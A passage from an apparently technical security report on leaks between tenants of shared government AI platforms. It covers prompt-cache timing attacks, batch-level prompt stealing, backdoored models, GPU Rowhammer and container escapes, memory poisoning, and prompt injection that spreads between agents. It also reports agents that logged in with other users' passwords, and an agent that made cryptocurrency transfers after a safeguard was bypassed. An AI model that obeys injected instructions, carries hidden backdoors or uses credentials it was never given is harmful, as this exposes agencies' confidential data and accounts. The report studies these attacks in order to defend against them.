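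An attacker can try to average out the noise by repeating the comparison. Abu Bakar calculates that a majority vote over nine comparisons would raise the success rate from 69.5% to 89.5% in ordinary traffic, but only from 52.5% to 56.2% at the noisiest level. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent. Against a real victim they often wouldn't be, because the first test puts the guessed text into the shared cache, so a second test would be fast whether or not the victim had ever sent that text.

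Pennas and colleagues also found that heavier load and faster processors narrow the gap, while longer shared openings and larger models widen it. They could barely detect a gap for a model with half a billion parameters. A government platform with large models and lengthy standing instructions is therefore more exposed on two counts. Heavy use offsets this only while it lasts, and an attacker can wait until the evening. Abu Bakar explicitly declines to call load a defense.

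Cache entries are also removed sooner under heavier load. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker recovered less text once there were more than 200 users, because new requests pushed the victim's entry out of memory before the attacker had finished. Limiting the processor to less than 70 GB of memory had a similar effect. Each simulated user sent only 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together made less than one request a second, a light load for one processor that a busy service would easily exceed. But an operator that moves old entries to cheaper storage instead of deleting them loses this protection.

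Rate limits help more against attacks that need more guesses. USAi allows three calls per second, so one key can send at most 900 requests in the five minutes that a cache entry lasts if nothing renews it. That would cover the 60 requests for the body-mass form but not the 1,502 or more that an unknown prompt took on average. PromptPeek would do worse than these figures suggest, because the published counts leave out the bursts of filler requests it sends to keep the queue full. A rate limit does not stop someone who tests a single supplier's name, and an attacker with several keys can send several times as many requests.

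### The price of separate caches

The simplest complete defense is to give every tenant its own labels. vLLM can do this with a salt, an extra value included in the first block's hash. Each label is computed partly from the previous one, so a different salt changes every label in the prompt, and one tenant's request can no longer match another's entry. vLLM added this option, which is off by default, after the leak was listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-46570.

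The large providers also separate their customers' caches, though at different levels. According to Pennas and colleagues, OpenAI separates them by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Microsoft's Azure by subscription, Amazon's Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. Audits have tested whether services keep to such boundaries. On a shared government layer, whether the provider's boundary separates the agencies depends on who the provider's customer is. If GSA calls Bedrock from one account for all the agencies on USAi, Amazon's boundary doesn't separate those agencies' caches from each other. GSA would then have to separate them itself, and it hasn't said whether it does. In GovAI Hosting, each agency has its own cloud account, so the provider's boundary should keep the agencies' caches apart.

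Separation costs memory, because each tenant needs its own copy of text that all of them use. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, where each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes. One token then needs

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB.

A shared preamble of 2,048 tokens, such as a platform's standing instructions, takes 640 MiB. Twenty agencies with separate copies need 12.5 GiB, although they could all use one copy.

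Llama3-70B has these dimensions. When Pennas and colleagues ran it on two H100 processors, 56.6 GB remained for the cache. The twenty copies would take up more than a fifth of that space, and a single copy about 1%. Chu and colleagues tested instructions of 8,192 tokens. At that length, twenty copies would take 50 GiB and leave almost nothing for the agencies' own documents. Keeping a separate copy for each user would be harder still, since roughly ninety copies of the shorter preamble would fill the cache.

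In practice the engine would delete copies and recompute them when needed, which adds delay. In Chu and colleagues' first measurements, separate caches for each user lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% on Llama-2-70B. In longer conversations the increase reached 50% on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and 118% on DeepSeek-R1. The slowdown on a given platform would depend on how often its users repeat one another. In three collections of prompts, the reuse rate between users was 9%, 25% and 63%.

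If each tenant has a separate label, cache hits reveal nothing about other tenants, but they still leak information between users within the same tenant. For example, if a whole agency is one tenant, an employee can still test what colleagues in the personnel office have been asking.

Another way to keep tenants from learning anything would be to leave the cache shared but hide its speed by delaying fast answers or adding random pauses. Chu and colleagues argue against this because uncached answers sometimes take very long. Cached answers would have to wait nearly as long to be indistinguishable, which would remove most of the benefit of caching. Delaying only the first token may also hide too little, since *Mirage*, a defense published in November 2026, assumes that the attacker can time the whole answer as it streams in.

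### Sharing only harmless text

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, marks every new cache block as private to its sender, then runs three checks in the background to decide whether other users may reuse it. Pattern rules look for personal data such as e-mail addresses and identity numbers. A small language model looks for personal details in less obvious forms. The large model that the service already runs decides the doubtful cases, using the recent conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests need that last check. A slow check delays reuse of the block by other users but doesn't delay the answer.

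In long conversations, SafeKV reduced the extra wait for the first token from 50% to 12% on the Qwen model and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1. Its total output was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches. A much simpler rule, which shares only the fixed instructions, did slightly better than SafeKV when all requests opened with the same long instructions. The simple rule may be enough for a platform whose users' requests have little else in common.

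In more than 94% of the periods in which they probed, attackers in Chu and colleagues' tests could not reliably tell cached sensitive text from uncached sensitive text. The remaining leaks come from text that the checks wrongly pass as harmless. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary personal data but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts in which the context makes a detail sensitive. SafeKV looks mainly for personal data, so it may miss other sensitive text, such as a supplier's confidential bid. Operators can add their own terms to the pattern rules, but each agency has to identify the terms it needs.

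As a backstop, SafeKV makes a shared block private again when its use looks like probing, and in one test the attacker then did no better than chance. However, Chu and colleagues define the trigger as a rise in the number of different users per cache hit in their design section, but as a fall in their security analysis. An attacker with many accounts would raise this ratio and an attacker with one account would lower it, so it is unclear which of them the system would catch.

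SafeKV's savings may also depend on spare hardware. Its code isn't public, so Pennas and colleagues rebuilt it on vLLM to compare it with their own system. In their version, the small model used 2.6 GB of the processor's memory and took about two seconds per check, compared with an average of less than 125 milliseconds in the original paper. SafeKV clearly outperformed separate caches only when the checks ran on a separate processor. A competitor's reconstruction is limited evidence, but the difference is large enough that an operator should measure SafeKV's performance before relying on the published gains.

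### Separating after suspicious reuse

CacheSolidarity, which Pennas and colleagues built, restricts sharing based on who uses the cached text, regardless of its content. Each cache entry records the user who created it. When a second user's request starts with the same text as a cached entry, that user can reuse that text, and the system flags the last matching block. From then on, anyone else can reuse the text up to the flag but not another user's text beyond it. An attacker who tries one name after another in a known form therefore soon reaches a flag at the end of the common text, and every later guess is slow, whether right or wrong.

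The bookkeeping adds only 0.007 milliseconds per request and 32 bytes per cache entry. Across the test workloads, CacheSolidarity stayed within 5% to 10% of the performance of unrestricted sharing. Compared with separate caches, it achieved up to 70% more reuse and up to 30% lower delay. Most of these tests had ten users, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform on a platform with thousands.

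Pennas and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. The system cannot protect a secret in the first block, because no earlier block can carry a flag. It also cannot stop an attacker whose first guess is right, because it flags a block only after it is reused. They estimate that about 3% to 4% of prompts with secrets remain exposed, mostly to lucky first guesses. But they simulated the guessing with a general language model that had no information about the victim. A rival bidder who wants to know whether an agency is reviewing a particular contract needs to test only one, well-informed guess. The 3% to 4% estimate is much too low for such an attacker. Pennas and colleagues recommend separate caches for services that need complete protection.

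CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when timing differences are too small to exploit. It estimates this from the request rate and average prompt length, using measurements the operator made beforehand. In a ten-minute test on Llama2-13B, the attacks stopped succeeding when the threshold was about 60% or more. Abu Bakar's results suggest that a switch based on average load could turn the protection off too early, because the signal in those tests depended more on how unevenly requests arrived than on how many there were, and it partly recovered under the heaviest load.

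### Binding entries to the requester

An optional salt protects tenants only if somebody sets it correctly on every request. Addagada's KVGov takes that choice away from the caller. The server computes the salt σ from the requester's authenticated identity and a secret that only the server knows, and puts it into the first label:

h₀ = H(σ, block 0)

The later labels are computed as before. A tenant that doesn't know the secret cannot produce another tenant's labels, however many guesses it makes. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. The larger drawback is the loss of shared entries, which is the same under any complete separation.

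The case for KVGov's security rests more on this argument than on its experiments. In Addagada's simulation, every attack succeeds without the salt and none succeeds with it, but the simulation assumes fixed response times, and Addagada says both results follow from how it was built. The simulated "PromptPeek" also differs from Wu and colleagues' attack because it compares response times across a list of known prompts. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defense, emptying the cache after each session, which still let 10% to 20% of attacks succeed.

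KVGov can separate users only if the server receives a different identity for each. USAi receives only the API key, so KVGov would separate one agency's assistant from another's but not the procurement officer from a colleague who uses the same assistant. KVGov also doesn't protect caches that match questions by similarity, because a salt doesn't make similar questions less similar. For those caches, the operator would have to give each tenant its own index.

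To recover some of the lost sharing, Addagada proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, where private text begins. All tenants would then share one copy of the preamble, which in the twenty-agency example would take 640 MiB instead of 12.5 GiB. For a 2,000-token preamble followed by 119 private tokens, Addagada estimates a wait of 41.2 milliseconds, which would preserve 93% of the time that full caching saves. The share preserved drops to an estimated 63% if only 1,500 of the 2,119 tokens are preamble. Nobody has measured either figure on a working system, and current engines have no setting for adding the salt partway through a prompt.

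Addagada argues that leaving the preamble unsalted gives an attacker nothing, since it is the same for everyone who shares it. That holds if every tenant already knows the preamble, but one who doesn't could try to guess it, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments templates took the fewest guesses per token. Addagada also notes in the same paper that preambles often contain confidential policies and tool descriptions. An operator could safely share the instructions USAi gives to all agencies, but not those a single agency has written for its fraud investigators. The serving software can't distinguish the two, so somebody has to mark where the private text begins.

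## Experiments on leaks through shared batches and processors

A salt keeps one tenant from matching another's stored text, but it has no effect on batching, in which the processor computes several tenants' requests together. In most language models this does not endanger confidentiality, because the calculation for each request uses nothing from the others. The leaks researchers have found come from exceptions, in which the engine calculates one number from the whole batch and applies it to every request, or makes requests compete for a limited number of places.

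### How a neighbor changes a result

Rounding is the easiest exception to illustrate with numbers. Engines often store values in 8 bits instead of 16, called quantization, to save memory and speed up the calculation. Engineers can round a model's weights once, before anyone uses the model. The intermediate values the model computes differ for every prompt, so many engines choose the rounding scale while the model is running, which is called dynamic quantization.

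A simplified scheme might divide the range from zero to the largest value in the batch into 127 steps. If an attacker's request produces the value 0.30 and the largest value in the batch is 1, each step is 1/127, or about 0.0079, and 0.30 is 38.1 steps. The engine stores 38 and later reads it back as 38/127, or about 0.299. If another tenant's request in the same batch raises the largest value to 10, each step grows to 10/127, or about 0.079, and 0.30 is only 3.8 steps. The engine then stores 4 and reads it back as about 0.315, so the other tenant's request has changed the attacker's result even though the attacker sent the same request.

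An attacker can learn little from one such value. A neighbor's maximum of 5 would also give 0.315, a maximum of 7 would give 0.276, and a neighbor whose values are all below the attacker's own maximum would have no effect. But a model rounds thousands of values in layer after layer, with a new maximum each time. Two different neighbors rarely have the same effect in every layer, so the attacker's final output can identify the neighbor's text almost uniquely.

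### Three attacks on the batch

Research on stealing prompts this way began with *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack on a type of model that has several alternative modules, called experts, in each layer and runs only some of them on any given token. In the version attacked, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch until it is full, so tokens from different requests compete for places. With 32 requests of 40 tokens and eight experts, each expert has room for 32 × 40 ÷ 8 = 160 tokens.

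The attacker fills an expert with high-scoring text until one place is left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the guessed token and the victim's token have the same score, and the one that comes earlier in the batch gets the place. If the guess is wrong, their scores differ and their order makes no difference. The attacker therefore sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and checks whether its own output changes in the expected way.

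Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words in full, with about 100 queries per character to the target model. They gave the attacker a lot of help, including a copy of the model, control over where each request went in the batch and the ability to make the victim's request appear repeatedly. The target was only the first two layers of Mixtral, a public model, and the researchers had replaced its router with the vulnerable kind and rounded the router's numbers to produce ties. The secrets contained only lowercase letters.

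The attacker also had to work out which experts had processed its text, which in principle takes 2^(D×N) runs of the local copy for D layers of N experts. Two layers of eight experts would take 65,536 runs, and ten such layers would take about 10²⁴. Yona and colleagues considered the attack infeasible against real systems at the time. They recommended keeping users' data independent within a batch, or at least randomizing the batch order or the experts' capacity.

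An attacker who can alter the model doesn't need this guessing. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, added a few operations to a model's computation graph, the list of steps the engine carries out. The model behaves normally until a prompt begins with a secret trigger. The added operations then copy another user's answer into the attacker's, or replace that user's answer with the attacker's. Both attacks always work once triggered, because they only copy memory from one place in the batch to another.

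Copying doesn't reveal the victim's prompt, so Küchler and colleagues also built a version that pushes the model to repeat the prompt in its answer. With the best choice of layer, it succeeded in 88% to 100% of tests on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. The attacker cannot choose who shares the batch, so it is hard to target one agency, but a random victim may be enough on a platform where every tenant is a government agency.

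Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker to find such backdoors before deployment. It gives each user's input a label and follows the labels through every operation in the graph. If any part of one user's output carries another user's label, the model fails the check. They ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models. It proved 361 files free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and reached no conclusion on the other 1,050. The checker works only when the size of every table of numbers is known in advance and it has a rule for every operation, and many models don't meet these conditions.

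The 269 leaks were unintended, and all came from one standard operation for dynamic quantization, which computes its scale over the whole batch. The sample contained only files in the ONNX format, many chosen because they were quantized, so 269 out of 1,680 is not an estimate of how many services leak. A passing verdict also applies only to the input size the checker tried, and a backdoor could activate only at a different size.

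Küchler and colleagues thought the quantization leak might be difficult to exploit. A year later, in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) exploited the leak, which they call Quantamination, without altering the model. The attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's while the model writes both answers, one token at a time. At each step, the attacker records the probability of the most likely token in its own answer. It then runs its request through a copy of the model, batched with one candidate for the victim's token at a time, starting with the most likely, until the copy produces the same probability to within about one part in a million.

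| Model (parameters) | Victim's text | Runs finished in four hours | Tokens recovered correctly | Candidates tried per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (1 million) | Children's stories | 100 of 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories (1 million) | Wikipedia text | 12 of 100 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| Pythia (70 million) | Wikipedia text | 96 of 100 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | Wikipedia text | 88 of 100 | 100% | 985 |

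The accuracy figures exclude runs that didn't finish, which matters most for the TinyStories model on unfamiliar text. The attack recovers the model's response to the victim, not the prompt, although a response often repeats much of the question.

Rate limits would help less here than against attacks on the prompt cache. If the model is public, the attacker tests the candidates on its own computer, and the service receives only the one request that shared the victim's batch. If the model is closed, the attacker has to test the candidates through the service and fill whole batches with its own requests, which is much harder to do on a busy platform.

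Nobody has shown the attack on a live service. The experiments used batches of two and models hundreds of times smaller than those an agency would use. In a larger batch, the attacker could fill the remaining places with copies of its own request, but only if no third tenant's request arrived. Variation between runs could also easily disrupt the match to one part in a million. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times to a commercial Llama service, with the randomness setting at zero, the reported probabilities varied. An attacker couldn't make the measurement used in these tests on a service that doesn't return probabilities.

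### Which deployments leak, and what fixes them

Yona and colleagues had to change Mixtral's router to carry out their attack, so an ordinary Mixtral server doesn't meet the attack's conditions. The backdoor attack threatens any operator that runs a model file from a source it hasn't checked, and third parties often convert models to new formats and republish them. The rounding leak depends on a setting, and Foerster and colleagues found both safe and unsafe choices when they surveyed the common engines.

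| Software and mode | Scale computed over | Leak between users |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, 8-bit rounding switched on at launch | Whole batch, by default | Yes |
| SGLang, "per-tensor" 8-bit option | Whole batch, if selected | Yes |
| ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, dynamic quantization | Whole batch, by default | Yes |
| vLLM with a model prepared by its compression tool | Each token | No |
| SGLang's other 8-bit modes, and DeepSpeed | Each token | No |
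| TensorRT-LLM, default 8-bit modes | Fixed before deployment | No |

Computing a separate scale for each token eliminates the rounding leak. It is also more accurate, and it can be faster on current processors because they don't have to search the whole batch for the largest value. This fix therefore reduces performance much less than separate prompt caches do. An agency that runs vLLM itself can check its launch settings in a few minutes, but one on USAi would have to ask GSA, which would have to ask Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

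Operators can defend against altered models by getting models from trusted sources and by running Küchler and colleagues' checker. The checker took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models and has to run only once for each deployed version. Operators could also put only one tenant's requests in each batch, which would stop all three attacks between tenants but make batches smaller and leave processors idle.

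### Leftovers, bit flips and container escapes

Data can also leak between tenants through the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, describes a flaw named LeftoverLocals that let one tenant read cached keys and values left in shared GPU memory by another tenant's session. The security company Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw in January 2024 and found it in processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not in Nvidia's. Apple fixed its newer chips, and AMD introduced a protective mode that administrators have to switch on.

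Nvidia's cards are vulnerable to a different attack, called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. If a program activates one row of cells often enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. The technique is more than ten years old on ordinary computers. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000. The attack produced only eight flips, but flips in a model's weights could lower its accuracy by up to 80%.

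A few bit flips can do far more harm when the attacker can choose which bits to flip. The GPU keeps page tables, which record what part of its memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in the attacker's own page table so that it pointed to another page table, which the attacker could then rewrite. This let an ordinary program read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers stole secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library and copied a language model's weights. By changing a single instruction in a standard mathematics library, they also cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to zero.

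The same attack then took full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is the hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, but the attacker got around it by corrupting data that the driver lets the GPU write. Two other attacks from 2026 take over the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the BIOS default according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

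All of these attacks fail if the card's error correction is on. Error correction stores a check byte for every 16 bytes of data, corrects one flipped bit and detects two. Nvidia recommended it as the main defense, but it uses about 6% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then defeated error correction as well. Memory chips detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbors, so attackers also access decoy rows to divert this protection. Earlier GPU attacks accessed each decoy as often as the rows used to cause bit flips. GPUThor mostly accesses the rows that cause flips and returns to the decoys around the time the chip applies its protection. On an A6000 with error correction off, flips rose from 16 per gigabyte with GPUHammer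 to about 114,000 with GPUThor. Enough of these flips fall close together to overwhelm error correction when it is on.

With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error kills every program on the card and forces a reset. If each repair takes 18 minutes, the card would be out of service almost a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained full control of the host. Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program after detecting an error, and the attacker needs less than one millisecond if the IOMMU is off. The researchers also found one group of three flips that the card "corrected" to a wrong value without detecting the error, which gave them control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

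The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that this takeover works on four card models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The paper reports bit flips on all four but demonstrates the takeover with error correction on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented out the other three didn't let customers turn it on. The researchers found no flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory in most large AI servers, or on newer cards with the same memory type as the A6000. They argue that a triple flip would also get past the error correction in server cards, but they haven't produced one on those cards.

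The affected cards have no complete fix. Nvidia said in its August notice that a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research. Nvidia advises owners to switch on both error correction and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review how they share cards. The researchers advise against sharing a card between tenants who don't trust each other, The Next Web reports.

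Container escapes are easier to repair because they are ordinary software flaws. A container packages a program with its files but uses the host's operating system, and operators often rely on containers to separate tenants on one machine. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. An attacker could use a container file with a few hostile lines to run code with full privileges on the host and reach other tenants' data and models. Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8.

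Rowhammer and the container flaw both require the attacker to run its own code on the machine. A tenant that can only send prompts to USAi cannot do this. The risk is greater if a platform lets customers bring their own models or containers, or runs agents' code on the machines that serve the model. If it runs agents' code there, an injected instruction could give an outsider the same opportunity as a malicious tenant.

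### Confidential computing

Manufacturers mainly counter threats from the layers below the model with confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, so the cloud's own control software cannot read it. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 and later server GPUs extend the protection to the model. Data travels encrypted from the main processor to the GPU, which keeps it in a region that the host cannot read.

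A tenant also needs to know that this protection is on, so the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of what code it has loaded and how the machine is configured. The hardware computes a hash of the software at startup and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The tenant's program checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects before it sends a prompt or releases a decryption key. If the operator has swapped in an engine that copies prompts to a file, the hashes won't match.

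The slowdown from confidential computing has become modest. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on H100s, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX*, a 2026 system for confidential AI, shows the same pattern on the H200. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an operator should treat the lower range as a target and test its own setup.

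Most of the slowdown comes from moving data, not from the model's calculations. Each exchange between the main processor and the GPU adds a fixed delay, which a large batch spreads over many requests. Traffic between GPUs is also slower because it is encrypted too. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found switching models is slower as well. A platform that offers 27 models and loads some of them on demand might therefore slow down more than these benchmarks suggest.

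Confidential computing mainly protects tenants from the operator and the cloud company. It would stop a cloud administrator from reading the procurement officer's invoice in memory, which no gateway rule or contract can do. It protects much less against other tenants, because the protected boundary encloses the whole engine, where the model process must hold every tenant's text in readable form to compute a batch. If the engine rounds over the whole batch, another tenant's text still affects the attacker's answer. Attestation doesn't detect this leak, because it verifies only that the expected engine is running. Küchler and colleagues warn that their backdoors could get around hardware protection in the same way when several parties share a batch.

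Confidential computing also encourages operators to mix tenants, because its overhead is lowest with large batches and mixing tenants is the easiest way to fill them. Giving each agency its own protected machine would stop leaks between agencies, but it would leave processors idle, which sharing is meant to avoid. Attestation can still help on a shared engine if the signed hash covers the settings and the model file. An agency could then refuse to send anything unless the engine scales each token separately, salts the cache and runs a model that has passed the batch checker.

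Forough and colleagues list further limits. Response times and memory-access patterns can still leak information, and an operator can see when an agent calls a tool even if it cannot read the call. An operator may also be able to restore an old copy of a protected machine, so that an agent works from outdated records. Tools and document stores are often outside the protected boundary. Shortcuts taken for speed can also weaken security. In one 2026 attack they describe, researchers recovered the weights of a partly protected model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes.

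The guarantee also weakens if someone can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack using a device placed between the processor and its memory modules. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. By recording the traffic, the researchers could work out secret keys, including those that sign attestations on Intel machines. With such a key, an operator can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the researchers also used this to undermine Nvidia's GPU attestation. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Another attack from that autumn, Battering RAM, used a $50 device on machines with older memory.

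Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks. That is a reasonable limit for guarding against a remote intruder or an administrator at a keyboard, but it is less reassuring if the concern is the operator itself, whose technicians can enter the server room.

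## Experiments on agents that share a model, a memory or tools

Harm can also pass between tenants through channels that designers built on purpose. The procurement officer's assistant might keep notes that her colleagues' sessions also use, or send its findings to another agency's agent. Text can move this way without any fault in the engine, and neither a salted cache nor a separate processor would stop it. Sharing a model poses a different risk, because agents that use the same model are likely to fail on the same text even when no text passes between them.

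### One user's text in another user's work

An assistant with long-term memory saves notes from its sessions and looks up the relevant ones when a new request arrives. If a team shares the assistant, notes from one person's sessions can change another person's answers. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when no user intends harm. The study tested two agents, both running GPT-4o. One answers questions about hospital patients by writing database queries, and it reuses earlier queries as examples. The other carries out tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and reads the whole conversation history.

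In one case, a user asks for the number of patients "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question without explaining. The agent applies the first user's meaning and gives him the wrong count.

The researchers wrote 34 habits of this sort, each sensible for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three tasks that the agent had solved without it. Once the habit was in the shared memory or conversation, results changed in 60% and 71% of runs on the two hospital databases and in 57% of runs in Slack. A real team would presumably see lower rates, because the researchers picked habits that cause an error when applied to someone else's task. The form of the errors is more worrying than their rate, because 98% of the failures on one of the databases were confident wrong answers, which give a user no reason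 to check.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied shared memory containing passwords, which can do more damage than stored habits. It put 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users into one memory and gave agents tasks in AppWorld, a test environment with imitation versions of services such as Gmail and Amazon. For 85% of the apps that a task needed, the five notes retrieved included another user's login, but the agents rarely used it. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with plainly worded notes and in three of 60 runs with notes worded as if they were about the current user.

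So and colleagues therefore split the risk into factors:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(use, given exposure) × P(account changes, given use)

One experiment tested what leads a model to log in with another user's password. It replaced the user's own password in memory with another user's valid one and presented it as the user's record. All seven models tested then logged in to the wrong account, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. DeepSeek's model did so in 31 runs and changed the other user's account in 10 of them, or 29% of all its runs. When the user's own password was also in memory, the models almost never misused the other one.

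Ordinary task scores can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, agents passed AppWorld's official check while logged in as another user. In one of these runs, the agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Exposing a private fact can be harmful in itself. For *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 scenarios about office decisions, such as assigning work or discharging a patient. They recorded whether the decision required each fact in the scenario and which colleagues were entitled to know it. The users all cooperate, and every task can be solved without improper disclosure. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Sol with one agent per user, a coordinator between them and a strict instruction to protect privacy.

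| Memory | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong colleague | Needed facts gathered | Messages between agents per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 58.9% | 12.7 |
| Private to each agent | 10.1% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Shared by all agents | 34.8% | 66.4% | 5.7 |
| Private and shared | 36.5% | 65.5% | 6.1 |

Shared memory more than tripled the exposure, but helped the agents find what they needed with fewer than half as many messages. The measure counts a fact as exposed once it is in a store that the wrong colleague's agent can read, even if that agent never retrieves it. A leak in just one of the three runs is enough to count. The 34.8% figure is therefore closer to So and colleagues' first factor than to their final one.

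The models were good at leaving out personal facts unrelated to the task. A single agent with access to everything used only 0.2% of them, but it passed on 36% of the private details attached to a relevant fact, such as the medical reason for an employee's absence from a meeting.

### When a user means harm

A malicious team member can use the same channels. Defenses against prompt injection usually try to separate instructions from data, so that an agent ignores an order hidden in a document. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MURMUR* that this fails in a group, because a colleague's message is an instruction the agent would normally follow. They tested two real products on their own Discord server, where no outsiders were at risk. Continua, a group assistant, put one member's link into another member's reminder after they got past a safeguard. ElizaOS, a platform for building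 agents, transferred real cryptocurrency to another user's account.

If an agent saves what it learns from everyone, an attacker can influence other users' conversations without taking part in them. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced an attack that lets an ordinary user plant misleading records in a shared memory just by asking questions. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later reported success rates of up to 90.7% against agents running GPT-5.4 mini, with thousands of harmless records in the same memory.

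An agent's vulnerability to memory poisoning depends on both the memory's design and the model. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit. In *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, poisoned memory worked against most models, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant.

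### Injection that spreads between agents

Experiments in 2024 produced the kind of cascading infection that Reid and colleagues describe. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), agents in the Prompt Infection study copied a malicious prompt to the agents connected to them, and the Agent Smith study spread one through images. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Agent Smith simulated up to a million agents, which talked in random pairs. Few offices would let any agent talk to any other, so experiments that vary which agents can write to which others are more useful for judging a government platform.

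*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) used 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The researchers told one agent to give a wrong answer and counted how often the group's final answer became wrong. The effect was largest when every agent could write to every other, and up to 19% smaller when each agent could write only to the next in a chain. That is a modest gain for such a severe restriction, and part of it may come from agents sending fewer messages, since removing links also reduces the number of messages unless the experimenter holds it fixed (*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, 2026).

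*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) borrows a measure from epidemiology, the reproduction number. Here it is the average number of further agents to which one agent passes an unsupported claim. It was 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a network where a few hubs had most of the links. In the simplest model of an epidemic, a value of 0.86 means that one bad claim eventually affects

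1 + 0.86 + 0.86² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.86) ≈ 7 agents,

including the first. With a value above 1 the sum has no limit, so the claim can keep spreading until it runs out of agents. The study measured false claims, and injected commands may spread at different rates. Still, an agent that serves many agencies would be a hub, which is the less favorable of the two arrangements.

In *ValueFlow* (2026), which kept the shape of the network fixed, the spread still depended strongly on how easily each agent was swayed.

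Rules about who may write to whom also do little if every agent reads the same log. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes group chats in AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents, where all agents share one conversation history. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested even closer sharing, where a single model call chooses the actions of two robots. When the researchers put a hostile instruction into what the first robot observed, the second robot also acted on it in 60% of trials in one round and in all trials in another. With a separate call for each robot, the instruction didn't spread, although the robots still shared a planner and memory. Each condition had only five trials, so the result is promising but preliminary.

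Hostile text can pass between assistants that have no direct connection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) considers personal assistants that belong to different people and keep private memories. An assistant with the text in its memory writes it into a new document, its owner shares the document, and the next person's assistant reads it. The text must stay in memory and reappear in a document each time, so the spread can fail at every transfer. A ban on messages between agents wouldn't stop it, though, because people share the files themselves.

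Some of this research describes its results as worms, after the programs that spread by themselves between computers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, is rightly more careful and treats one finding about skills that agents copy from each other as evidence only about what happens under that study's five-round procedure.

### What a common model adds

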